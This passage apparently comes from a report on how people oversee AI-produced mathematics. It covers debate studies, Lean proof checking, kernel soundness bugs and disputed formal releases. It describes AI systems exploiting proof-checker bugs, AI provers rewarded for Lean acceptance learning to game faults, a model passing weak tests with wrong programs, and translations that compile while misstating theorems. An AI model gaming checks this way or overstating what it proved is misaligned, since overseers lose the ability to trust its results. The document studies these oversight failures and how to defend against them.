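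Debate also improved the judges' sense of how sure to be. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between stated probabilities and what turned out to be true. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Judges did only slightly better than that after hearing both sides in a debate (0.231), and worse after hearing one side in a consultancy (0.335).

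### Trusting a system that is usually right

The consultants in both of those studies argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong about half the time. A real AI system may be right far more often, and a person who knows this has good reason to trust it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, tested people in that position. They gave each of 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants saw GPT-4's answer and explanation, and knew that GPT-4 was right most of the time. They then researched each question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up to help them check its answer.

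The lists did not improve people's accuracy. People with the lists were right 73% of the time, people without them 74%, and GPT-4 75%. Someone who accepted every answer without reading it would have matched or beaten both groups on accuracy, but would also have accepted every wrong answer.

Researching GPT-4's wrong answers even made people more confident in them. Many treated their failure to find a contradiction as confirmation. One wrote that no information "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that it must be correct. Experts who reviewed the lists of suggested questions for GPT-4's wrong answers thought that only 39% of the questions were likely to lead a layperson towards the truth. The critic in the tree example gave much more help, because it named the fault and supplied an input that proved it.

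A longer version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (2025), describes an earlier experiment in which 192 people talked to GPT-3.5 about similar questions. Half first read arguments that the model had written for both answers. This group's overall accuracy was 73%, not significantly higher than the other group's 69%. But Recchia and colleagues found, in an analysis they had not planned in advance, that this group did better on the questions the model got wrong. The model was right three-quarters of the time, so this benefit had little effect on overall accuracy.

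Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a 2022 experiment in which people working with a chatbot outperformed both the chatbot alone and people alone. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more messages with the chatbot were right less often. They may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the chatbot's answers to the rest, which beats either one alone without anyone detecting an error. That strategy stops working as oversight once the system can answer every question the person can.

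The hardest baseline for an oversight method to beat is a system that argues for its own answer. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which a method had beaten this baseline with human judges and a leading model. Carro and colleagues' October study isn't such a test, because the researchers told the consultant which side to argue.

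## What people must still check when a proof assistant accepts a proof

A persuasive debater may win over a human judge, but nobody can talk a proof assistant's kernel into accepting a bad step. People still have to check what the proof establishes and whether the kernel really checked it. In November 2026 Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician behind the Xena blog, proposed four questions to ask about a Lean proof, particularly one written by AI:

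1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the proof rest only on the standard axioms?
4. Does a second kernel accept it?

Programs can answer the last three, provided that somebody runs them. The first needs a reader who understands both the mathematics and Lean.

### The statement and its definitions

Buzzard's example of a mismatch is the version of Fermat's Last Theorem that allows zero. In Lean it can be written like this:

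```lean
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
```

The second line means that *x*ⁿ + *y*ⁿ never equals *z*ⁿ when *n* is at least 3, which fails when *x*, *y* and *z* are all 0. Requiring only *z* to be positive wouldn't repair it, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. A correct version makes both *x* and *y* positive:

```lean
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z n : ℕ, 0 < x → 0 < y → 3 ≤ n → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
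```

Buzzard expects any mathematician who knows Lean to notice the error in the first version. The theorem's name doesn't show what was proved, since a user can call any statement `Fermat`. The Lean community's guide *Did you prove it?* warns that a user can even redefine the natural numbers or the operations on them, so a line that looks like the famous theorem can mean something else.

A reader therefore has to check the definitions behind the symbols too. Experts have reviewed the definitions in mathlib, of which Hales counts over 100,000, but research mathematics often needs definitions that mathlib lacks. Buzzard describes a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that depends on more than 10,000 lines of code outside mathlib.

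Buzzard's other example is the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The company Axiom has announced a machine-checked proof. The file that states the theorem imports over 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, a library written by AI. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that matter, including those of the sporadic groups, which fit none of the list's infinite families. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully.

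He thinks the best evidence that Axiom's statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. The proof is good evidence against many possible mistakes. If the definition of one sporadic group described something else, the real group would be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false and unprovable. But a successful proof can't expose a mistake that makes the theorem weaker. If one entry on the list were so broad that it covered every simple group, the theorem would be trivial, and the proof assistant would still accept the proof.

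### Compilation

When a Lean project is compiled, the kernel checks its proofs. The Lean community's guide calls for a complete project instead of a single file, because new versions of Lean come out every month and a project records which versions it needs. The project's build also has to include the file with the main theorem. Otherwise the build can finish without errors even though that theorem was never checked.

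Someone who receives a proof from an AI system should compile it themselves, though this can be hard. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and the company had to lend him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He had also isolated the code in a sandbox, because Lean code can run other commands while it compiles and could in principle delete his files.

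Success messages can also be wrong. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a bug in older versions of Lean that let one command report success although the kernel had not accepted a proof. At least three proofs by the AI system DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on the bug. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, Ilunga (2026) used a different bug outside the kernel, since patched, to make Lean's editor show its marks of approval beside a nonsensical proof.

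Even when the code compiles, the text around it may overstate what it proves. *The Footprint Moved*, from the website Artificial Wasteland, applies Buzzard's questions to the 26 Lean files behind the site's own pages. It reports that six kernels accepted all 26, but two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean, and thirteen statements on the site's pages claimed more than the files proved.

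### Added axioms and unfinished steps

Users can write `sorry` in place of a step they haven't proved yet, and they can add any axiom they like. The false claim about the shop's price is easy to prove this way:

```lean
axiom changes_cancel :
  ∀ p : ℚ, p * (120/100) * (80/100) = p

theorem price_returns :
  ∀ p : ℚ, p > 0 → p * (120/100) * (80/100) = p :=
  fun p _ => changes_cancel p

#print axioms price_returns
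```

The kernel accepts the theorem because it follows from the axiom. The last line tells Lean to list every axiom the theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems, and the list includes `changes_cancel`. If the proof or any theorem it relies on has an unfinished step, the list includes `sorryAx`. For a finished proof in ordinary mathematics, the list should contain no axioms except the three standard ones, `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`.

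An extra axiom can be legitimate. In a discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) said that someone might assume an important earlier result that is too hard to verify in Lean, but added that every axiom makes a proof "twice as hard to trust".

The Lean Language Reference arranges the available checks in order of strictness:

| Check | What it adds | What the user still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
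| Blue check marks in the editor | The kernel accepted a proof of this theorem | The imported files and any axioms |
| Listing the axioms | No unfinished steps or unexpected axioms | The honesty of whoever wrote the imported files |
| `lean4checker` | The kernel checks the stored proofs again, which catches theorems that bypassed it | That no imported code attacks the computer or changes the statement's meaning |
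| `comparator` | The proof establishes a statement kept in a separate file | That statement, the sandbox, `comparator`, the kernel and Lean's logic |

The manual recommends `comparator` for checking unreviewed AI proofs. The user first writes the statement in a file that the AI system can't change. `comparator` builds the AI's proof in a sandbox, exports it, and runs the kernel on it outside the sandbox. It also checks that the proved statement matches the one in the user's file. The user can ignore everything the AI system wrote, but `comparator` won't catch a mistake in the user's own file.

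### The kernel and the bug of July 2026

A soundness bug is a fault that lets a proof assistant accept a proof of a false statement. One such proof can be used to prove any statement, because anything follows from a contradiction.

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which he had produced with AI help. The conjecture says that any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. The disproof was invalid, although nothing in it was marked unfinished.

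In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, de Moura (2026) traces the fault to how the kernel handled user-defined data types. When a definition used one type inside another, the kernel built an auxiliary type. If none of the type's fields mentioned a parameter, the auxiliary type omitted that parameter, so the kernel never checked it. The disproof had an ill-formed expression in such a parameter. Lean's normal front end would have caught the error, but the disproof's code sent the definition directly to the kernel.

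On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. The developers had a fix within an hour. According to the release note *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) in the Lean Language Reference, `comparator` did not protect against the error because the faulty kernel accepted the proof there too.

A second kernel should have caught the problem. The current version of nanoda, an independent kernel written in another programming language, did not have this bug, but a week-old version accepted the disproof because of an unrelated bug that its developer had just fixed. The same hidden expression happened to get past both the official kernel and this older version. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the nanoda bug. Another kernel, lean4lean, had the same fault as the official one because its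 author had copied that part of the design. A second kernel, like a second human reviewer, helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first.

AI also helped find other faults. Six days before the fix, *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) had repaired a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin found with GPT-5.6 Sol, but that bug did not affect `comparator`. A researcher at OpenAI then used a cybersecurity AI system to find several more, and nanoda caught all of them.

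By October, a single command could run all four of Lean's additional kernels. Claude, working under close human supervision, had written one of these, con-leche, and proved it consistent. The proof, which the official kernel checked, assumes that set theory is consistent and shows that everything con-leche accepts is true in a mathematical model. A program that follows con-leche's design therefore can't accept a contradiction. Compiler faults could still cause errors, so the developers made a version in Rust and proved that it follows the same algorithm. De Moura reports that con-leche checks all of mathlib in about 100 seconds, but that the current method of running extra kernels doesn't scale to the largest projects, one of which exceeds 50 million lines.

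Even a perfect kernel relies on Lean's logic being consistent. Hales cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner that showed how to translate a closely related logic into standard set theory with some extra axioms about very large sets. A contradiction in the logic would therefore give a contradiction in that set theory, and few mathematicians expect to find one there.

For now, kernel bugs seem less dangerous than wrong statements. The Collatz exploit needed unusual code and two separate faults to get past both kernels, and a precise report led to a quick repair. But an AI system that is rewarded whenever Lean accepts a proof could learn to exploit such faults, just as Wen and colleagues' model learned to pass weak tests with wrong programs.

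### How often formal statements are wrong

Specialists make mistakes in formal statements even when they work slowly. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) spent ten months writing 50 Lean statements by hand. Each statement expresses the main result of a recent paper in the Annals, one of the top mathematics journals. The group, which included Buzzard, mostly chose results that were easy to state with mathlib's existing definitions. They reviewed every statement in depth and then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol search for errors.

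| Outcome of the AI audit | Statements, of 50 |
|---|---|
| No significant problem | 32 |
| Mistake in the Lean statement | 11 |
| Missing assumption in the published paper | 7 |

At least 11 of the 50 statements (22%) were still wrong after expert review. The true share may be higher, because the AI systems may have missed some errors. The team corrected all 11 before release and has heard of no further errors. By October, others had submitted accepted proofs of 40 of the 50 statements. Those 40 can't be false, but one could still be weaker than the paper's theorem.

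The seven missing assumptions were mostly trivial. For example, a theorem about random polynomials fails for degree 2, and another paper doesn't mention that a set must be nonempty. A third theorem bounds a positive number by a multiple of log ℓ, which is zero when ℓ is 1. Mathematicians would supply the missing conditions automatically, but a Lean statement that followed the paper word for word would be false. A faithful translation therefore sometimes has to depart from the text to capture what the writer meant.

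Browning and colleagues also give figures for Formal Conjectures, a collection of mostly open problems. By October 2, 2026, its maintainers had merged 511 fixes for faulty statements, and the collection contained 3,604 statements. This is about one fix for every seven statements, although some statements may have needed more than one. Errors may last longer in such a collection because open problems have no known proofs that would fail and reveal them.

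Older test sets have similar faults. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) examined 488 competition problems widely used to compare AI provers. They found 16 that could not be proved as written, and corrected over 300 Lean statements, many of which had been easier than the original problems. An AI system could therefore get credit for some problems by proving something easier.

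### Translations by AI

*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI translations of mathematical statements into Lean compile but misstate the original. Eight AI systems translated 227 statements from university textbooks. A translation passed if it compiled and two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness.

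The best system was an agent that could search mathlib and read Lean's error messages. Its translations compiled for 87.2% of the statements but passed for only 57.7%. Three human reviewers examined all 67 translations that had compiled and failed. A majority judged 54 of them wrong and 13 faithful. A separate expert confirmed 67 of 70 translations that had passed. These figures suggest that about 61% of the statements had a faithful translation and that three in ten of the translations that compiled were wrong.

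Lean's error messages contributed to this gap. Without any tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 translations that compiled, of which 45 passed the faithfulness test. With error messages alone, 203 compiled and 127 passed. The messages helped, but nearly half of the additional translations that compiled failed the test. A high number of steps was also a warning sign. About 83% of runs with one or two steps passed, compared with 11.5% of those with 19 to 24, although harder statements may also take more steps.

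The human reviewers often disagreed. On 69 translations that GPT-5.2 had rejected, pairs of reviewers gave the same verdict 70% to 75% of the time. After adjusting for chance, their agreement was only 0.12 to 0.27, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The majority also accepted at least two translations that were later confirmed wrong in Lean. One omitted the condition *a* ≤ *b*, without which the statement is false, and the other required a group to have the same structure as an object that no group can match.

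Newer models did much better. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 had only one attempt and no tools, but over 94% of their translations compiled, and GPT-5.2 accepted 83% of each model's statements. A review by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol found translation errors in only four of the 54 rejected translations and attributed most of the other rejections to misjudgements by GPT-5.2. In nine cases where GPT-5.2 had graded two translations of one statement differently, Lean proved the two equivalent.

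These results don't give the newer models' full error rate, because nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted. The textbooks are public, so the models may have seen them in training. Claude Opus 5.5 also reviewed some of its own work. Still, four errors among 54 rejections is a much lower rate than 54 among 67.

Better translation also makes a judge's warnings less reliable. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 10% of faithful translations and wrongly accepts 10% of unfaithful ones. If 300 of 1,000 translations are unfaithful, it rejects 270 of them and 70 faithful ones, so 79% of its warnings are correct. If only 10 are unfaithful, it rejects 9 of them and 99 faithful ones, so 8% of its warnings are correct. A supervisor who gets used to false alarms may ignore correct warnings too.

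### A set of matrices without an identity

One of the agent's errors shows why reviewers disagree. The matrices here are square tables of numbers. Multiplying a matrix by the identity matrix, *I*, leaves it unchanged, just as multiplying a number by 1 does. The inverse of a matrix *A*, written *A*⁻¹, is the matrix that gives *I* when multiplied by *A*. Some matrices have no inverse, just as 0 has no reciprocal.

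The textbook statement is that a nonempty set of matrices contains *I* if it is closed under products and inverses, meaning that multiplying two members or inverting one always gives a member of the set. The one-line proof is that if *A* is in the set, then so is *A*⁻¹, and so is their product, *I*.

In outline, the agent's translation was:

```lean
theorem contains_identity
  (G : Set (Matrix (Fin n) (Fin n) ℝ))
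  (nonempty : G.Nonempty)
  (products : ∀ A B, A ∈ G → B ∈ G → A * B ∈ G)
  (inverses : ∀ A, A ∈ G → A⁻¹ ∈ G) :
  1 ∈ G
```

Here `G` is the set, `∈` means "is a member of", and `1` is the identity matrix. Each line seems to match a phrase in the English. But mathlib defines an inverse for every matrix, using the zero matrix when there is no inverse in ordinary mathematics. With this convention, users don't have to prove that an inverse exists each time they write one.

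Now let `G` contain only the zero matrix. `G` is nonempty, and it is closed under products because zero times zero is zero. It is also closed under inverses, because in mathlib the inverse of the zero matrix is zero. Every condition holds, but `G` does not contain the identity matrix, so the translation is false for matrices of every size from 1 × 1 upwards. To fix it, we can add the condition that every matrix in `G` is invertible, which is implicit in the textbook's wording.

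The three human reviewers gave this translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10, and the two language models gave it 6 and 10. Someone who compared it phrase by phrase with the English would have found nothing wrong. A reader could catch the error only by knowing mathlib's convention or testing the statement on the zero matrix.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues list more conventions of this kind. In Lean, 2/0 is 0, the square root of −1 is 0, and 2 − 3 is 0 in the natural numbers. A formula can therefore look identical to one in a textbook but mean something different in these cases.

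### Aids for people who review statements

The simplest aid shows the original statement beside its translation. *EconCSLib* (Garg, 2026) describes a system that does this for research papers in economics and computation. For each paper, an AI agent collects the definitions and theorem statements in one short file, separate from proofs that can exceed 100,000 lines. A dashboard records which translations a person has checked. The short file reduces the reading considerably, but Garg doesn't report how many errors people catch with the system. The system is meant for researchers who don't know Lean, yet Garg says the supply of people who know it limits the checking of translations. The short file also relies on shared definitions that people may not have reviewed.

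Translation back into prose seems to suit such readers better. One AI system turns the Lean statement into English, and a person or another AI system compares the result with the original prose. Ospanov and colleagues tested a fully automatic version on two translation systems, each with up to 128 attempts per problem.

| Translation system | Problems passed by the automatic judge | Problems passed by human experts |
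|---|---|---|
| Herald | 97.5% | 62.7% |
| Kimina | 98.4% | 90.6% |

The judge gave the two systems almost the same score, although the experts found one much better. The judge must have passed Herald on at least 93% of the problems where the experts failed it. When each system had a single attempt, automatic evaluation was stricter than the experts for both systems on this test, so the judge wasn't simply lenient. With 128 attempts, a system probably has a good chance of producing a wrong translation that the judge passes. A person reading the English version would face a similar problem, though the result doesn't show how well they would do. An AI system that reads the matrix statement may write "closed under inverses", which hides the error.

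Programs can test a statement on specific cases without relying on its wording. If a statement is supposed to hold for every set of matrices, a program can try the set containing only the zero matrix. Ammanamanchi and colleagues built programs that search for values that make a statement false and for conditions that contradict each other. They ran these and other checks on 13 versions of five collections, about 10,000 problems in all, and got 4,833 warnings, 398 of which came with proof of a serious fault. The total number of warnings isn't an error rate, because the collections overlap and many warnings may be harmless.

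Contradictory conditions are especially dangerous because they make a theorem easy to prove. One problem concerned the smallest number of steps *N* after which a sequence repeats. The Lean version required that the sequence not repeat after any smaller number of steps, including zero. But every sequence repeats after zero steps, so no sequence could meet the condition. A theorem is automatically true when nothing can meet its conditions, so Lean accepted a trivial proof.

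A program can also compare two translations of the same sentence by trying to prove that each implies the other. Zhang and colleagues did this for 183 pairs of translations that had passed their test and proved 113 pairs equivalent. The other 70 remain undecided, since a failed search for a proof doesn't show that the statements differ. Even when two translations are equivalent, that is weak evidence that they are correct if both translators overlooked the same convention.

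AI auditors have the best record so far. When instructed to test special cases and try to disprove the *Annals* statements, they found the 11 mistakes that experts had missed. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the two-model review flagged 47 of the 57 translations that the human majority had rejected, as well as the two errors that the majority had accepted. Where two human reviewers agreed, it matched them 84% to 91% of the time, compared with 77% to 84% for the third reviewer. But an auditor may miss the same errors as the system that wrote the translation, and someone still has to decide whether each warning is right. A warning is much easier to judge when it comes with a counterexample, like the critic's failing input in the debates about code, than when it is only an opinion.

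Dependency tracing helps when a project contains many theorems and it isn't clear which of a paper's results they cover. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (Venturim, Silva and colleagues, 2026) presents LeanTrail, which divides the work between a language model and an ordinary program. The model judges whether a Lean statement matches one in the paper. The program follows everything that the Lean proof relies on and looks for unfinished steps. The model never receives the program's result, so it can't report an unfinished proof as complete.

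In one project, LeanTrail found a theorem whose quantifiers were in a different order from the paper's. The paper claimed that a single constant works in every case, but the Lean version let the constant depend on the case. The difference is like that between "there is a height that no building exceeds" and "every building has a height that it doesn't exceed". The second statement is true however tall the buildings are.

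LeanTrail assigned the right status to about 92% of 98 items from three projects with either of the two models tested, but the models made different mistakes. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, about 18% of the results it reported as fully formalised were not. With GPT-6 Sol, all such reports were correct, but it missed about half of the fully formalised results. Only seven of the 98 items were fully formalised, so both error rates are uncertain. GPT-6 Sol's errors are safer for a supervisor because they lead to extra checking instead of misplaced trust. Venturim and colleagues still advise that a person confirm any result marked as formalised before relying on it.

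## What happened when large machine-checked results were released

In the autumn of 2026, AI companies released several machine-checked results that were far too long for anyone to read. Outsiders had to decide what to believe about them, and they checked some much more thoroughly than others.

### Fermat's Last Theorem

Anthropic released its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem around the start of September. Mathematicians have accepted the theorem since the 1990s, and the formal proof drew little attention, as Lance Fortnow noted on the blog Computational Complexity (2026). Buzzard told Anthropic that he couldn't make any claims about the code until he had seen it compile, and he managed to compile it only on a large machine that the company lent him. Few outsiders have such a machine, and a check on borrowed equipment isn't fully independent, because the lender could in principle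 tamper with the equipment.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with the company's AI system, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the inputs at which the zeta function equals zero. Mathematicians use these zeros to study the distribution of prime numbers. The formal statement was already in mathlib. Slightly rearranged, it reads:

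```lean
∀ s : ℂ, riemannZeta s = 0 → s ≠ 1 →
  (∀ n : ℕ, s ≠ -2 * (n + 1)) → s.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. The statement excludes 1 because the zeta function is undefined there in ordinary mathematics, while a function in Lean must have a value everywhere.

In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the proof passed all four of Buzzard's tests. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives many of the details.

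| What needed checking | Who or what checked it |
|---|---|
| The statement is the Riemann hypothesis | Experts in Lean and number theory, who had vetted mathlib's definition |
| The code compiles | Sutherland and dozens of others, who got the same exported proof |
| The proof uses only the standard axioms | Sutherland, with Lean's axiom listing |
| The code proves mathlib's statement | `comparator` and con-leche, using a separate file that the community wrote |
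| Every step is valid | Lean's official kernel, con-leche, nanoda, lean4lean and others |

The separate file, with everything it depends on, contains 51,692 definitions and theorems, all from Lean and mathlib. The full proof contains about 1.47 million, so people had to trust the meaning of at most 3.5% of them.

Sutherland also published the exported proof, which anyone can check without compiling the code. The fastest checker, con-leche, needs about 50 gigabytes of memory, a tenth of what Buzzard had on the borrowed machine, and took just over three minutes on 64 processor threads. The version of con-leche that comes with Lean neither accepted nor rejected the proof, because it didn't support one kind of data type in it. Another checker, lean4lean, reached its limit on computing steps for five files, but accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. An inexperienced user could have mistaken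 either result for a rejection.

Claude's involvement made the checking a little less independent. Claude found the proof and wrote con-leche, and Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. But Claude did not write nanoda or lean4lean, and dozens of people reproduced the same export, so someone would probably have found a fault in Claude's work.

Cutts (2026) reports in *AI is turning math into a science* that Alpöge published a four-page summary and withheld a 250,000-page AI-written draft, which he considered "slop". Outsiders therefore had no prose proof to judge. Cutts estimates that just reading the Lean code would take more than 13 working years.

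A version with 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length, appeared on November 25. Michael Rubinstein (2026), an outside mathematician, confirmed both versions with computer checks and reported the checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. At Cutts's assumed reading speed, the short version would take about 16 working days to read, though following the argument would take much longer.

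### OpenAI's 722 papers

The Riemann proof was a single famous result, and dozens of people worked on it at once. OpenAI's October 6 release contained 722 papers in 372 groups of results, from about 4,000 problems the company had given its model, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). OpenAI said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking and that the company was sharing Lean versions of many of the proofs.

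Buzzard's figures on the Xena blog allow a rough breakdown:

| Papers | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No Lean code | 432 | 60% |
| Lean code that doesn't state the main theorem | about 38 | 5% |
| Other Lean code | about 252 | 35% |

One of the 38 or so papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. Buzzard calls this corollary an impressive achievement but not the headline result. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main theorem, and *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) warns that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". But a reader who sees Lean code with a paper could easily assume that Lean has checked its main claim.

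OpenAI withdrew three papers for errors within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Buzzard says that a sign error was the cause and that none of the three had Lean code. The lack of code is what one would expect, since a kernel would reject a step with a wrong sign, but it is weak evidence by itself. 60% of the papers had no code, so three picked at random would all lack it about one time in five. If the three share a single mistake, they count as one case, and the chance is 60%.

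Five weeks after the release, nobody had systematically run Buzzard's four tests on the Lean code, though Buzzard had no reason to think it would fail them. Ordinary AI output is more likely to get this much attention than as much as the Riemann proof got.

Meta's release in spring 2026 suggests that serious errors can get through when AI systems do most of the reviewing. The company announced that its AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 checked declarations. Other AI systems did most of the checking for faithfulness. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who then looked at individual books. Meta reported in its paper that it had formalised 56% of the target statements in one book, but Jack McCarthy could not find any statement without a fatal error. Another user found that the project had proved only the parts of an algebraic geometry book already in mathlib.

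### Proofs about 123 software libraries

On October 22, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs it had found. This kind of work used to be very slow. Verifying one operating system kernel, seL4, took 20 person-years, according to Anthropic's announcement, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026).

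One of the proofs, for a library for RISC-V chips, guarantees that single-threaded test programs built from the library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Testing can't usually guarantee this, because it covers only the inputs that somebody tries. But the proof doesn't cover larger inputs, multi-threaded programs, or other programs that use the library. It also doesn't rule out wrong answers. The program that calculated a bathroom floor's area as 72 square feet instead of 50 could have had a proof of this kind, since it never crashed. A supervisor who reads only that a library is "formally verified" can't tell which of these problems the proof rules out.

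### The Navier–Stokes dispute

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar problems asks whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that under the equations its speed becomes infinite somewhere after a finite time. On September 8, OpenAI announced a proof that this can happen. It released a formal proof in Lean along with the prose proof (Cook 2026, *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*).

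Bastounis and colleagues object that the two proofs don't correspond, and give a small example of how this can happen. They gave ChatGPT a wrong proof of a true theorem, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², but the correct factorisation is (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). When they asked ChatGPT to write the wrong argument in Lean, it produced a correct proof instead, which Lean accepted. Someone who then marked the written proof as checked in Lean would be vouching for a wrong argument.

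They describe two mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof:

- Lemma 8.6 of the paper limits the size of a solution's derivatives up to order *m*, using derivatives of another function up to order *m* + 4. The Lean version needs derivatives up to order *m* + 5, so it proves less. The two proofs add up different infinite series, and the Lean series requires the extra derivative.
- Inequality 10.19 limits the effect of pressure when two solutions are compared. The paper's limit depends on the size of the difference between the flows. The Lean limit also depends on how sharply that difference varies in space, and its proof uses a different method. On the other hand, the Lean version holds at every moment, and the paper's only at almost every moment.

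Bastounis and colleagues say that checking such passages by hand is delicate and highly time-consuming. GPT-6 Astra described each mismatch in about three minutes, but the researchers had already told it which passage to examine.

Neither mismatch casts doubt on the theorem. The Lean proof uses its own versions of the two results, and the kernel accepted it. Bastounis and colleagues agree that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct. They argue, correctly, that Lean's acceptance is not evidence that the prose proof is right, but they do not claim that it is wrong. OpenAI does not appear to have replied.

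Whether this matters depends on what a reader wants to use. A reader who needs only the final theorem can ignore the prose. But a mathematician might use the paper's Lemma 8.6 in other work, believing that Lean had checked it, when Lean had checked only a weaker lemma.

OpenAI could have reduced this risk by listing the differences. *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026), which AI systems largely wrote, includes a list that matches every numbered statement and proof step to a piece of Lean code and notes where the two differ in form. The human author checked the main Lean definitions and statements. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026), on a theorem from quantum computing, includes 25 "gap notes" and the instructions for an audit that compared the formal statements with the original paper.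 Readers still have to trust or check such lists, but the lists show them where to look.

### Is faithful translation impossible?

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is harder than any computational problem. For example, suppose a textbook defines *n* as the smallest natural number for which some equation has no solution in natural numbers. It then defines *r* = 1/(*n* + 1) and states that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1. This statement is trivial, but it has meaning only if *n* exists.

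The equation *x* + *y* = *n* always has a solution, *x* = *n* and *y* = 0, so there is no smallest *n* without one. But Lean's usual function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty, so *n* becomes 0, *r* becomes 1, and the kernel accepts the remark.

A faithful translator would have to detect that *n* doesn't exist. For equations with enough variables, no program can always detect this, even if it could solve the halting problem (deciding whether any program eventually stops). Versions of the example can be made harder than any fixed level in the standard ranking of unsolvable problems.

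This result is about a translator that must be right in every possible case, and it shows little about how often translators go wrong in practice. People can't settle every such case either. A translator can also avoid the problem by writing "if *n* exists" into the Lean statement, or by asking the textbook's author. The Navier–Stokes mismatches can be explained more simply. As Bastounis and colleagues themselves say, an AI system that succeeds whenever Lean accepts a proof has no incentive to preserve the original argument.

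### A correct answer to a less interesting question

Another complaint about the Navier–Stokes result is that it doesn't address the question most experts wanted answered, which is what happens when no outside force acts on the fluid. The official problem, written in 2000, includes an option that allows such a force, and OpenAI's proof relies on one designed to cause the blow-up. "The most important problem is unsolved," the mathematician Luis Silvestre told Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*. Three other mathematicians soon proved that OpenAI's method can't work without such a force.

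Comparing the formal statement with the official one would not have revealed this, because the proof does solve the official problem. The people who noticed knew why the problem mattered. An AI system could exploit a loophole in a software specification in the same way, and a reviewer would have to know what the specification was for to notice.

### The argument over understanding

The debate about proofs that nobody reads is much older than Lean. In 1979, Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process, in which colleagues read, criticise, generalise and use the proof. They thought formal proofs of program correctness were too long and mechanical to go through this process, and so could not earn the same trust.

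*Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) argues that part of this claim survives the success of proof assistants, which many people thought had refuted it. A program can compare a formal statement with an informal question only if somebody first writes the question in formal language. That version might not match the question either, so at some point a person has to judge, unaided, whether a formal object means what they had in mind. This argument is sound, but the judgement doesn't have to be difficult. People who used PICK, the tool that finds cases where formulas disagree, only had to decide whether a word such as "aba" should count.

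DeMillo and Lipton, two of the original authors, restated their case after OpenAI's October release. In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), they call the release industrial pollution and raise objections about specification, regress and utility. They put the number of machine-verified papers at 162. This may be an earlier count than Buzzard's 290, since OpenAI had said it would add more Lean code.

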